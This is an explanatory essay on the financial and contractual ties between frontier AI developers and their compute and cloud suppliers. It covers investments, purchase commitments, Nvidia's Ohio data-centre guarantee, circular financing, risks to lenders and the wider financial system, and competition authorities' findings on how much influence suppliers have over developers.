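# Should regulators monitor the ties between frontier AI developers and their compute suppliers?

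## What ties frontier AI developers to their compute suppliers?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They depend on compute, the processing capacity (mainly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs the models. They get most of it from a small group of chipmakers, data-centre owners and cloud companies. Several of these suppliers also hold shares in the developers, and one of them, the chipmaker Nvidia, has promised to cover certain losses if OpenAI stops paying for a data centre.

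*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) calls for public authorities to monitor dependencies in compute, cloud infrastructure and models, as well as the changing finances of the largest AI companies. Its three authors are economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. A more concrete version of the idea is a register of ties, a confidential record of the contracts, investments, guarantees and dependencies between developers and suppliers. A regulator could use it to look for suppliers that have gained control over the companies they supply, and for systemic fragility, a state in which trouble at one company can spread through its ties and disrupt many others.

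The proposal is a branch of compute governance, the use of access to compute, or of information about it, to oversee AI development. Governments can count or restrict chips more easily than they can restrict algorithms or data, because chips are physical goods from a handful of producers and a large training run needs a great many of them. Most work on compute governance is about who is training what, which requires information on how many chips a customer is using and for what kind of model. To keep a register of which companies depend on which others, a regulator would also need to know what each company has promised to buy, on what conditions, and who pays if it cannot.

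### From chipmaker to developer

Frost and colleagues divide the AI industry into five layers: compute, infrastructure (data centres and cloud services), data tools, models and applications. Most of the ties discussed here connect the compute and infrastructure layers to the model layer.

Nvidia designs the processors that many of the leading models train and run on, but it relies on other companies to make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips, SK Hynix in South Korea supplies memory, and ASML in the Netherlands sells chipmaking machines. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had reached $390 billion by 25 October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Multi-year contracts for memory account for most of the latest increase.

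The processors go into data centres. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the few companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. In some projects another company owns the building and leases it to whoever will use the machines. Tom's Hardware reported that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. All other customers, including neoclouds, bought $47.5 billion, nearly triple the amount a year earlier.

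Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet work in most or all of the five layers of this chain, according to Frost and colleagues, who also found that the listed American giants worked in an average of two layers each in the early 2000s and three to four more recently. Google trains frontier models and runs its own cloud, so much of its dependence on compute is inside one corporate group and would mostly be missing from a record of contracts between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also develop frontier models, but they have only a limited business in compute or cloud services and build up capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

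### The kinds of tie

The simplest tie is a sale of chips. CoreWeave, for example, buys processors from Nvidia and rents out the capacity. A cloud contract lets a developer use processors it does not own. For a frontier developer, such a contract usually contains a purchase commitment, a promise to buy a stated amount of capacity or chips over several years, often subject to conditions. *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások*, an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that OpenAI had a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business and in February 2026 added $100 billion to it, over eight years. Suppliers still have to earn such sums. CoreWeave reported contracts worth about $104 billion at the end of June 2026, and it will earn that money only if it meets the contracts' terms on service and availability.

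Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Nvidia's largest such stake is in OpenAI. It is putting $30 billion into a private funding round there, according to Liu and Mishra's *Who's paying whom?* Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Part of that went to companies that finance infrastructure and to other private businesses. In August, Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's publicised investments in frontier developers alone at nearly $50 billion.

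A cloud company can pay for shares in an AI developer with cloud credits instead of money. These credits let the developer use the company's servers up to a stated value. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion, half of it in credits. The developer can spend $500 million wherever it likes and the other $500 million only with its investor, though the headline figure includes both.

A guarantee is a promise to pay another company's debt, or to buy its unsold capacity, if a stated event occurs. Nvidia gives guarantees to neoclouds that need to raise money for chips. According to SemiAnalysis's *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026), Nvidia promises the neocloud a minimum revenue from a set of chips, whether or not anyone rents them. The neocloud can still rent them to other customers, and Nvidia takes a share of any revenue above the minimum. If the minimum were $100 million a year and customers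 paid only $70 million, Nvidia would owe the neocloud $30 million. If they paid $130 million, Nvidia would collect part of the extra $30 million. Nvidia's future commitments to neoclouds stood at $32 billion in October 2026, according to Osmonbekov.

A developer can also lease a whole data centre. The owner is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one asset and borrow against it. Lenders rely on the rent for repayment, so the value of their loan depends on the tenant, even though the tenant didn't sign it. OpenAI's lease in Ohio is similar, although the owner has other projects and so isn't a special-purpose vehicle. SB Energy, a SoftBank-owned company that builds data centres and power plants, will own the campus, and OpenAI will pay rent for 20 years. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports that SB Energy had not settled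 how to raise the money in August 2026, and that people with knowledge of the matter expected a mixture of equity, loans against the project and perhaps bonds.

Most of these arrangements are ordinary business on their own, but their overlap raises concern. In circular financing, a company funds another company that it also trades with, typically a supplier funding its own customer. Liu and Mishra give the example of Firmus, an Australian builder of data centres. Nvidia has invested in Firmus, supplies the technology for its data centres, and has signed up as a customer at Firmus's site in Indonesia for up to $30 billion over six years.

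In a study dated 1 October 2026 and summarised by Világgazdaság, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found 972 investment links among 1,246 AI companies between 2021 and 2025. Deals in which the investor and the company it invested in also did business with each other made up 46.4 per cent of the total value. That percentage is probably less exact than it looks, because the researchers counted each whole funding round, including money from investors with no commercial tie. They also give legitimate reasons for such deals. A supplier may understand a customer's technical needs better than an outside investor does, and the customer secures access to scarce capacity. Overlap on its own therefore does not prove that demand is artificial.

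### Four relationships and four kinds of sum

Press coverage tends to add together sums that have little in common. The table separates them for four relationships. It uses the terms the companies announced, as Világgazdaság reports them, except for the $2 billion that Nvidia paid for CoreWeave shares, which comes from Liu and Mishra. These are opening terms, which companies sometimes revise. The Amazon row, for example, is an extension of an older contract.

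| Relationship | Money paid | Money promised on conditions | Purchase commitment | Estimated value of a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI (October 2025) | No new money at that date | None reported | OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | About $135 billion for roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, on Microsoft's valuation |
| Microsoft and Nvidia with Anthropic (November 2025) | Not stated | Up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia | Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity | Not stated |
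| Amazon and OpenAI (February 2026) | First instalment of $15 billion | A further $35 billion | OpenAI to buy $100 billion of cloud services over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion | Not stated |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave (capacity agreement public since September 2025) | $2 billion for CoreWeave shares | Nvidia to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, until April 2032, under an agreement worth at least $6.3 billion | CoreWeave's chip orders: amount not stated | Not stated |

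The figures in a row measure different things, so adding them gives a meaningless total. Microsoft's $135 billion is an estimate of what its existing shares in OpenAI were worth, while the $250 billion is what OpenAI committed to spend over the coming years.

Amazon is to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI is to buy another $100 billion of services from Amazon. Even if OpenAI spent the whole investment on those services, it would have to find half of the new commitment elsewhere. Microsoft's $5 billion investment in Anthropic would cover a sixth of what Anthropic has promised to spend on Azure. So the suppliers' money can start these purchases, but most of the payment has to come from the developers' customers or other investors. The reported terms don't specify how much of each investment arrives as cloud credits, and the headline sums don't show whether the suppliers also gained any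 rights over the developers' decisions.

Unlike a purchase commitment, Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave covers only the capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. Nvidia therefore pays when demand for compute is weak, which is also when its own chip sales would suffer.

### Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus

The largest guarantee is for the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium-enrichment plant. The guarantee's reported size changed considerably between July and August 2026, and figures from the negotiations still circulate alongside the signed figure.

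*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee and a further $350 billion of financing for chips. Mint pointed out that Nvidia's filings at the time contained about $3.5 billion of guarantees. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5 per cent during trading on the July reports. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed guarantee had dropped below $120 billion by 14 August and that the companies signed on 17 August with a cap of $105 billion.

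Part of that drop reflects a change of scope. Constantin linked the July figure to the whole campus, but the signed guarantee applies to the first 4.25 gigawatts of an eventual 8. (A gigawatt here measures the power available to the computers.) If the July figure did cover all 8, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $25 billion for the signed cap. Nvidia would then have cut its exposure per gigawatt by about a fifth, much less than the drop in the headline figures. Nvidia (2026) did not mention the chip financing when it announced the signing.

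Under the signed terms, SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will be the tenant. Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment and will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose shareholders already include SoftBank and OpenAI. Nvidia may also choose to extend its support to the rest of the site.

The guarantee is a residual value guarantee, a type also used in car leasing. A third party promises that an asset will still be worth a set amount if the person leasing it walks away. *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) sets out the terms from Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia's obligation begins if OpenAI misses lease payments for any reason, including insolvency. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that SB Energy then has to look for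 another tenant at the same price and, if it finds none, for a buyer. Nvidia pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum and what SB Energy recovers, and could also take over the lease itself.

Suppose the guaranteed minimum for a building is $10 billion and SB Energy recovers $7 billion by selling it. Nvidia would owe the remaining $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, but Nvidia would most need that protection if OpenAI were insolvent, when OpenAI could probably repay little of the money.

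Accounts differ on what the minimum includes. Dina says the guarantee covers the value of the buildings but not OpenAI's rent. According to Cyprus Mail, Nvidia said the guarantee covers part of the lease and power payments as well as a minimum value for the site, and Hong agrees. Avcioglu reports that the filing ties the minimum to "the affected lease", which may be why both readings are possible. The difference affects estimates of Nvidia's losses, because a building can keep its value while rent goes unpaid.

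Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, denied that the deal was circular financing and said that Nvidia was securing long-lived sites for its equipment. He also said that the campus could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion in revenue, Cyprus Mail reported. Nvidia is thus risking a loss of up to $105 billion to make perhaps twice that in sales to a tenant in which it owns shares. Securing sites is a fair reason for Nvidia to want the deal, since suitable land and power are scarce, but it does not make the financing any less circular.

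None of the $105 billion is at risk yet, because Nvidia's obligation for each of the nine guaranteed buildings on the campus starts only when that building is ready for service. The first is due in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. The exposure will rise to the cap as buildings open, then fall over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays, according to *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026), the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's report on Nvidia's results of 17 November. The guarantee can end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. By then, Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees had reached $118 billion. Excluding the Ohio campus, the total was $13 billion, up from $3.5 billion three months earlier. Nvidia had not yet paid anything on any of its guarantees.

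## How could trouble at one company spread to the others?

Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees if data-centre tenants stopped paying rent, which is most likely when demand for AI services is weak. Nvidia would then also be selling fewer chips, and its shares in its customers would be losing value. Its losses could spread to its other customers and their lenders. Supplier funding also makes demand look stronger than it is, which may lead the industry to build more than it needs. If many companies run on the same provider's machines, a technical failure can spread among them even without financial ties.

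### A supplier that owns part of its customer

When a customer gets into trouble, its supplier loses future orders. If the supplier also owns shares in the customer, the shares lose value at the same time, as Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* explains in a summary of research from the Bank for International Settlements.

Nvidia's exposure to such losses has grown quickly. Its shares in other companies were worth $35.1 billion in January 2026 and $93.9 billion in July, according to figures from its quarterly report cited in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Jason Lee, 2026). Shares in listed companies made up $42.8 billion of the July total, and their value can fall within a day.

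Suppose a downturn halved the value of the $30 billion that Nvidia is investing in OpenAI, and customers other than the hyperscalers cut their orders for Nvidia's data-centre products by a fifth. Nvidia would take a one-time write-down of $15 billion. It would also lose about $9.5 billion in sales each quarter, based on sales in the quarter to October 2026, and these lost sales would exceed the write-down within six months. Nvidia would normally save money by making fewer chips, but it has committed $390 billion to its own suppliers. Depending on the contracts, it might have to pay for memory it no longer needs, or cancel orders and pass the loss on to those suppliers.

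If chip orders fell, Nvidia could cut back on vendor financing, meaning the loans, investments and guarantees that a supplier offers so that customers can buy from it. Other customers that rely on this financing would then order fewer chips too. Foroohar calls this a legitimate concern in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*.

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave would probably suffer first. Világgazdaság reports that CoreWeave's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $2.575 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but it still made a net loss of $626 million. Interest cost it $640 million, a quarter of its revenue. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $1.51 billion. If other costs stayed the same, revenue could fall by about a third before those earnings became too small to cover the interest. The real safety margin is smaller, because CoreWeave must also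 repay its loans and replace ageing chips.

The same ties can also stop trouble from spreading. If one of CoreWeave's customers left, Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity would protect CoreWeave and its lenders at Nvidia's expense. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter and could easily do that for one neocloud. But if demand fell generally, Nvidia would have to meet claims from many companies at once while its own sales were falling.

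### Loans that fail together

Lenders usually protect themselves by lending to many borrowers. Suppose a fund makes five data-centre loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that all five borrowers default is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3.2 million. If all five data centres have the same tenant, and the borrowers default only when that tenant stops paying rent, the chance is 1 in 20. Real portfolios lie somewhere in between. A lender can't tell where its own lies unless it knows who the tenants are and who backs them financially.

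Much of this lending is private credit, meaning loans from investment firms rather than banks. Technology companies owed 22 per cent of all private credit in 2010 and 44 per cent, more than $1 trillion, in 2025, according to The Standard's *BIS says global market AI momentum showing signs of vulnerability*. These figures include companies that have little to do with AI. Still, a fund that lends to many technology companies may be less diversified than it looks.

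Borrowers with different tenants may still depend on the same few companies' spending. Rzeczpospolita's *Bańka AI może prowadzić do globalnego kryzysu finansowego* quotes the Bank for International Settlements' June 2026 annual report on this risk. If hyperscalers slowed or stopped their investment, borrowers all along the supply chain could struggle to replace the lost revenue and repay their debts. For example, a company that makes cooling equipment and one that leases out buildings could both miss payments if Microsoft or Amazon cut its investment.

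Lenders would then seize their collateral, which may be worth much less than they expected. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models the AI boom as a contest and finds that debt and circular stakes expose companies to fire sales of specialised assets in a bust. AI chips are useful mainly to other companies that run AI models, which would also be short of money. Each forced sale lowers the price the next lender can expect.

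Chips also lose value in good times. In the stability report summarised in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, the European Central Bank warned that many of the debts run longer than the economic life of the equipment they pay for, especially advanced chips. Late in such a loan, the lender depends almost entirely on the borrower's income. The Bank for International Settlements also sees a risk of "the same asset being pledged multiple times", according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). If two lenders each count on the same $1 billion of chips as collateral, they have at most $1 billion of protection between them.

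Companies can also use future income as collateral. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* cites OpenAI's $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle as an example of the long-term contracts that hyperscalers borrow against. A lender to Oracle may never have dealt with OpenAI, but the value of its collateral depends partly on OpenAI's ability to pay.

The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that some private credit funds were being more selective about data-centre and AI deals, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. It added that "stress at individual firms can affect financing conditions for similar projects". A default could therefore make lenders nervous and raise borrowing costs for a data centre with a different owner and tenant.

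Private credit funds were already under some strain. By June, according to Rzeczpospolita, investors had asked many of them for their money back, and some funds had blocked withdrawals. A fund in that position may have to refuse new loans even to healthy borrowers.

The European Central Bank judges that euro area banks are well prepared, with problem loans at a record low of 2.2 per cent in September, and sees the weak points in investment funds and hedge funds, Realtid reports. No AI developer's failure has yet spread through its suppliers to their lenders. Frank Smets, head of economic analysis at the Bank for International Settlements, told reporters in September that there were "no signs of stress" overall, though the debt and opacity of AI financing concerned him.

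### Demand that suppliers help to pay for

Supplier funding can also cause trouble earlier, while the companies are still building. *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Hera Hyeonseo Lee, 2026) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2025, with a significant part reportedly in cloud credits. OpenAI spent the credits on training its models, and Microsoft recorded that use as cloud revenue. That revenue growth supported Microsoft's share price, which helped justify the next round of investment.

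Lee concludes that the demand for compute is "partly manufactured". That fairly describes who paid, but OpenAI did use the machines and presumably needed them. It is harder to establish how much OpenAI would have bought with money from its own customers. Lee offers no estimate, and points out that Microsoft doesn't break down Azure's revenue by its relationship with each customer.

The source of a cloud company's revenue growth matters to companies outside the deal. A data-centre builder that sees cloud revenue rising by a third a year may build for continued growth at that rate. If half of that growth depends on the cloud company's own investments, that half could stop when the investments do, leaving the builder with empty data centres. Governments face a similar problem when they subsidise chip factories or approve power lines based on the same figures.

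Competition makes overbuilding more likely even without circular deals. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, most of the reward goes to a few winners, so each company invests partly to take the prize from its rivals. If a company spends an extra $10 billion to raise its chance of winning a $100 billion market from 20 to 35 per cent, its expected gain is $15 billion, so the spending makes sense for that company. But its rivals' expected winnings fall by the same $15 billion, and the industry has spent $10 billion without making the market any larger. Supplier funding lets companies stay in such a race for longer than their own income would allow.

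*Circular relationships among AI firms*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin of 1 October 2026, provides the best measure so far of how often funding and trade overlap. It studies 972 investment links among 1,246 companies. Between 2021 and 2025, other AI companies supplied 55.2 per cent of the investment that AI companies received, by value. AI companies placed 28.7 per cent of their own investment in the industry, according to Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics*.

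The 55.2 per cent includes investments between AI companies that never traded with each other, so it does not measure circular financing. The paper counts a deal as circular if the investor and the company receiving the money were also supplier and customer at any point in the five years. Circular deals made up 16.1 per cent of the investments between AI companies by number and 46.4 per cent by value, so the average circular deal was about four and a half times as large as the average other deal.

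The 46.4 per cent figure overstates how much money actually circulates, because of how the study defines and counts circular investment. An investment can qualify even if the trade was small or came years before or after it. The study also counts the whole funding round. Suppose a developer raises $10 billion, with $1 billion from its chip supplier and the rest from pension funds and other investors that have no commercial tie to it. The study records $10 billion of circular investment, although at most $1 billion could return to the supplier that provided it, and less if the developer spends some of that money on salaries.

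Large rounds tend to have many investors, so at least one of them is more likely to trade with the developer. This probably also explains some of the gap between the share by number (16.1 per cent) and the share by value (46.4 per cent). Most of the overlap is in large rounds, as the share by value shows, so the share by number is a better guide to how common the overlap is.

Some of the study's other results are less sensitive to this problem. In 73 per cent of the circular relationships the investor was a compute or infrastructure company, Boursorama reports, and in 64 per cent a company had invested in a customer. Such overlaps are also unusual elsewhere. In a broad sample of American companies, only 3.3 per cent of supplier relationships came with a shareholding, while 15.2 per cent of those in compute and related infrastructure came with some form of funding. (The second figure may cover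 more than shares, so the true difference could be smaller.)

Nvidia's share purchases could have paid directly for only a minority of its sales in the nine months to October 2026. Its accounts show that it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in that period. Even if all of that money had come back as chip orders, it would have equaled only half of Nvidia's revenue in the last three months alone. However, a company with Nvidia as a shareholder can borrow more from others, and Nvidia's guarantees make further loans possible without any payment from Nvidia. More demand therefore depends on Nvidia's support than Nvidia has funded directly.

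There is real demand from final customers too. According to Világgazdaság, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month at the end of March 2026 but was still making a loss. Its later sales figures are in dispute. Liu and Mishra cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than the company had suggested.

### When a shared provider stops working

Just after 7am on 20 October 2026, part of Google Cloud's London region failed. Google blamed a "power event". Most services were back by 4pm, and by 6pm Google said it had restored them for most customers, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*.

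During a Google Cloud outage, customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. Revolut has more than 80 million customers worldwide, though it's unclear how many the outage affected. It also hit the video system that courts in England and Wales use for remote hearings. The Criminal Bar Association warned that barristers could not proceed with trials, according to Geo News' *Google Cloud outage* (2026).

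Early lists of companies affected by the Google Cloud outage were probably too long. Users reported problems at HSBC, Lloyds, Royal Mail and others, but these reports came partly from a website that collects complaints. The Indian Express's *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026) cautioned that nobody had confirmed that all the problems were linked to Google, or even that all the companies used its cloud.

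The failure was in one of the region's three zones. Cloud companies divide regions into zones so that customers can keep a copy of their systems running in another zone, so some of the damage may reflect how customers had set up their systems. Even a company that pays for a backup may not be protected, because the backup may depend on the same infrastructure. Scott Dawson of the payments company DECTA asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier runs on the same Google infrastructure as their main one. In Britain, Google Cloud is already a critical third party, meaning a technology supplier that financial regulators can oversee directly, and two regulators asked it for more information after the outage.

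The three largest cloud companies, which are also among the main investors in frontier AI developers, all had failures within about thirteen months. Amazon's cloud had an outage in October 2025, and Microsoft's had one in November 2026.

The companies named in the October reports were banks, delivery firms and public services, not AI developers. A developer that ran its models in a single cloud region would be just as exposed, and so would every business that had built a product on those models. Developers can reduce this risk by using several suppliers, as OpenAI does with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. But each new supplier usually means another long purchase commitment, and often another investor, so more companies would lose money if OpenAI failed.

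An outage is also much easier to see than a chain of debts. Users notice within minutes, and Google's machines worked normally once the power was back. If a developer goes bankrupt, its suppliers and their lenders may spend months working out what they have lost.

### What the central banks have counted

In November 2026, three central banks published stability reports showing very large totals for AI companies' obligations. Most of these obligations are off the balance sheet, in contracts that American accounting rules don't yet treat as debt. For instance, a company records a lease as a liability only when the building is ready for use, even if it signed the lease years earlier.

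| Central bank | Total | Companies | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | More than $3 trillion | Seven of the eight companies in the European total | More than $1 trillion of signed leases that have not started, plus more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees |
| European Central Bank | $4.5 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic | Commitments off the balance sheet, including payments for data-centre leases, cloud capacity and chips |
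| Bank of England | More than $4 trillion | Hyperscalers | "Financial exposure", with no breakdown in Business Standard's report |

The first two rows come from Protos. A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for a stated amount whether or not the buyer uses it.

The two totals in the table cover different companies and may cover different kinds of contract, so they don't show that the European Central Bank found $1.5 trillion that the Federal Reserve had missed. The Bank of England's figure could include ordinary debt, or leave out chipmakers such as Nvidia and Broadcom, which are not hyperscalers.

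Adding up companies' commitments can also count the same capacity twice. Suppose Anthropic promises Microsoft $10 billion for cloud services, and Microsoft promises a landlord $4 billion for the data centre that will provide them. A total that includes both companies rises by $14 billion, although Microsoft will use part of Anthropic's money to pay the landlord. The total is still useful for tracing how a default would spread, because both promises are real, but it overstates what outsiders could lose.

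None of the totals is a forecast of losses. The Federal Reserve gives nominal values, so a payment due in fifteen years counts as much as one due next month. Guarantees counted this way would be included at their maximum, so Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus would add $105 billion, though none of it is at risk until the first building opens. Many commitments also pay for capacity that the companies expect to use or resell.

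Comparing one central bank's figures over time is more informative. According to Protos, the European total was 287 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies about $1.2 trillion in 2025. Unless the bank has added companies to its total since then, commitments have nearly quadrupled in a year.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, put the stakes that hyperscalers and chip designers hold in AI developers and young cloud companies at more than $100 billion. Of these figures, this one comes closest to measuring circular financing, but it looks low, because Microsoft valued its stake in OpenAI alone at about $135 billion in October 2025. Barr may have counted what the suppliers paid for their shares rather than their current value.

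### Lucent, and the strength of today's funders

The October bulletin compares circular AI deals with the lending of Lucent and Nortel, two makers of telecoms equipment. In the late 1990s both lent money to telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy equipment from the lenders. Lucent could report a sale immediately, but it relied for payment on customers that often had little income of their own. When the telecoms bubble burst, customers that failed could neither repay their loans nor order more equipment.

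Foroohar describes how the process reinforced itself at Cisco, which made computer networking equipment. Its customers had ordered more than they immediately needed because the market was growing so fast. When they couldn't repay their loans, Cisco lent less, and orders fell sharply by 2001.

Her comparison of size is less convincing. She puts Nvidia's vendor financing at just under $700 billion and Cisco's, in March 2001, at $1.3 billion. The Cisco figure covers only financed leases. The Nvidia figure must cover much more, since Nvidia's shares in other companies ($93.9 billion in July), its maximum exposure under guarantees ($118 billion in October) and its commitments to neoclouds ($32 billion) total about $244 billion, even if none of them overlap. Nvidia's support for its customers is certainly far larger than Cisco's was, but no like-for-like measure that these figures allow makes it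 several hundred times larger.

The form of the support differs too. Lucent mostly lent money, and a borrower that misses a payment can be in default the next day. Nvidia mostly buys shares in its customers, who never have to repay the money. That makes the customers less likely to fail, but leaves Nvidia worse off than a lender if they do, because shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy. Nvidia's guarantees are closer to Lucent's loans. Other companies lend the money, but Nvidia bears part of the loss if the customer can't repay it.

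Circular deals may also be more a sign of a coming crash than a cause of one. An essay republished by Asia Times makes this distinction and quotes Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School on the late 1990s, when internet start-ups bought each other's advertising to inflate their growth. He said today's AI companies have "tangible products and customers" but still spend faster than they earn. If the deals are only a sign, knowing about them would help a regulator see a crash coming, but banning them would not prevent it.

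A more common reply is that the companies paying for the AI boom are much stronger than Lucent's customers were. In November 2025, CNA's *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* summarised the optimists' view that the main spenders are profitable and have plenty of money and an undeniable business case. At the start of 2026 the evidence largely supported this. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", though they expected companies to fund more of their investment with debt and less from operating cash flow.

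By June, the investment plans of the five largest hyperscalers exceeded both their earnings and their free cash flow (the money left from operations after investment), Shivam reports in *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability*. Realtid reports that free cash flow had turned negative at most hyperscalers by November.

They have borrowed to cover the difference. According to CNA, large technology companies focused on AI issued an average of $32 billion of investment-grade bonds a year in the United States between 2015 and 2024. In 2026, hyperscalers had issued more than $200 billion there by November, more than six times as much, and Bloomberg counted more than $300 billion across nine currencies. These figures may not cover exactly the same companies. *Building AI on credit* (Eren 2026) finds that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements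 fund a rising share of AI infrastructure.

Investors have started to charge for the risk. The extra interest that hyperscalers pay on their bonds has risen relative to what other companies with the same credit rating pay, particularly on long-term bonds. The European Central Bank suggests that investors may consider the hyperscalers' ratings too generous.

Hyperscalers are not close to failure on this evidence. Their cash flow is negative because they have chosen to invest so much, and they could restore it by building less. The weaker companies don't have that option. CoreWeave already pays a quarter of its revenue in interest, and OpenAI needs outside money to meet its commitments. So the reply is right that Microsoft and Amazon would survive a downturn, but their suppliers and borrowers might not. Hyperscalers would protect themselves by cutting investment, which the Bank for International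 Settlements warned could leave many borrowers along the supply chain struggling to repay their debts.

There is more disagreement about how far the damage would spread beyond the industry. Foroohar argues that vendor financing makes booms and busts larger but rarely causes a full financial crisis. She adds that nineteenth-century railways did benefit farmers and the wider economy, though only after decades. According to The Next Web, the Bank for International Settlements warned in June that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 crisis did. The damage would depend partly on how much of the debt traces back to the same few companies, and no central bank has yet published an estimate.

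## Do investments and cloud contracts give suppliers control over developers?

A supplier can influence what a developer builds, sells and buys without owning the developer. The best evidence comes from competition authorities in the United States and Britain, which could read contracts and internal documents that outsiders don't see. They examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The British authority concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and that Google had no significant influence over Anthropic.

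Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came more from OpenAI's need for compute and the terms of their contracts than from votes. A regulator that tracked only shareholdings would have missed much of this influence.

### Four routes to control

The most familiar way for a supplier to gain control over a developer is through votes and board seats. Voting shareholders elect directors, who appoint the chief executive, approve the budget and decide whether to sell the company. A supplier with even one board seat hears the developer's plans early and can argue against them.

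A supplier can also obtain consent or consultation rights by contract. A consent right requires the developer to get the supplier's permission for certain decisions, such as licensing a model to another company. A consultation right only requires the developer to listen to the supplier's advice, but that advice is hard to ignore when the supplier runs the developer's servers.

Exclusivity and switching costs make it hard for a developer to leave its supplier. Suppose an exclusive supplier tells a developer that its new chips will arrive three months late, while the supplier's own AI team gets chips on time. The developer has to postpone its next model, even though the supplier hasn't forbidden it. If the developer could rent chips elsewhere within weeks, the supplier would risk losing a customer. A developer that can't leave may also avoid products that would annoy its supplier, even if the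 supplier never threatens it.

Finally, a supplier may have access to a rival's confidential information. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop their own AI models. A cloud company that knows which of a developer's products sell best can copy them, and if it knows the developer will run short of money in six months, it can hold out for better terms.

### The American study

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for a study without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The companies had to hand over their agreements, explain why they had made them, and describe any influence over each other's products, prices and staffing. They also had to provide senior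 managers' papers on exclusivity and competition, and whatever they had told other governments on these subjects. They supplied information until September 2024, and an FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), presents the results.

The staff found large shareholdings but little formal voting power. They cite press reports that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board but gave up the position in 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. In some internal documents, companies recognised that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright, though not every company welcomed the idea.

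At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff added that companies had used these rights to differing extents, so the existence of a right doesn't prove that it changed any decision.

The evidence on exclusivity is more concrete. At least one developer's contract effectively required it to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly. The developer couldn't release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better version for its own service, which limited when and how it could compete with its supplier for customers.

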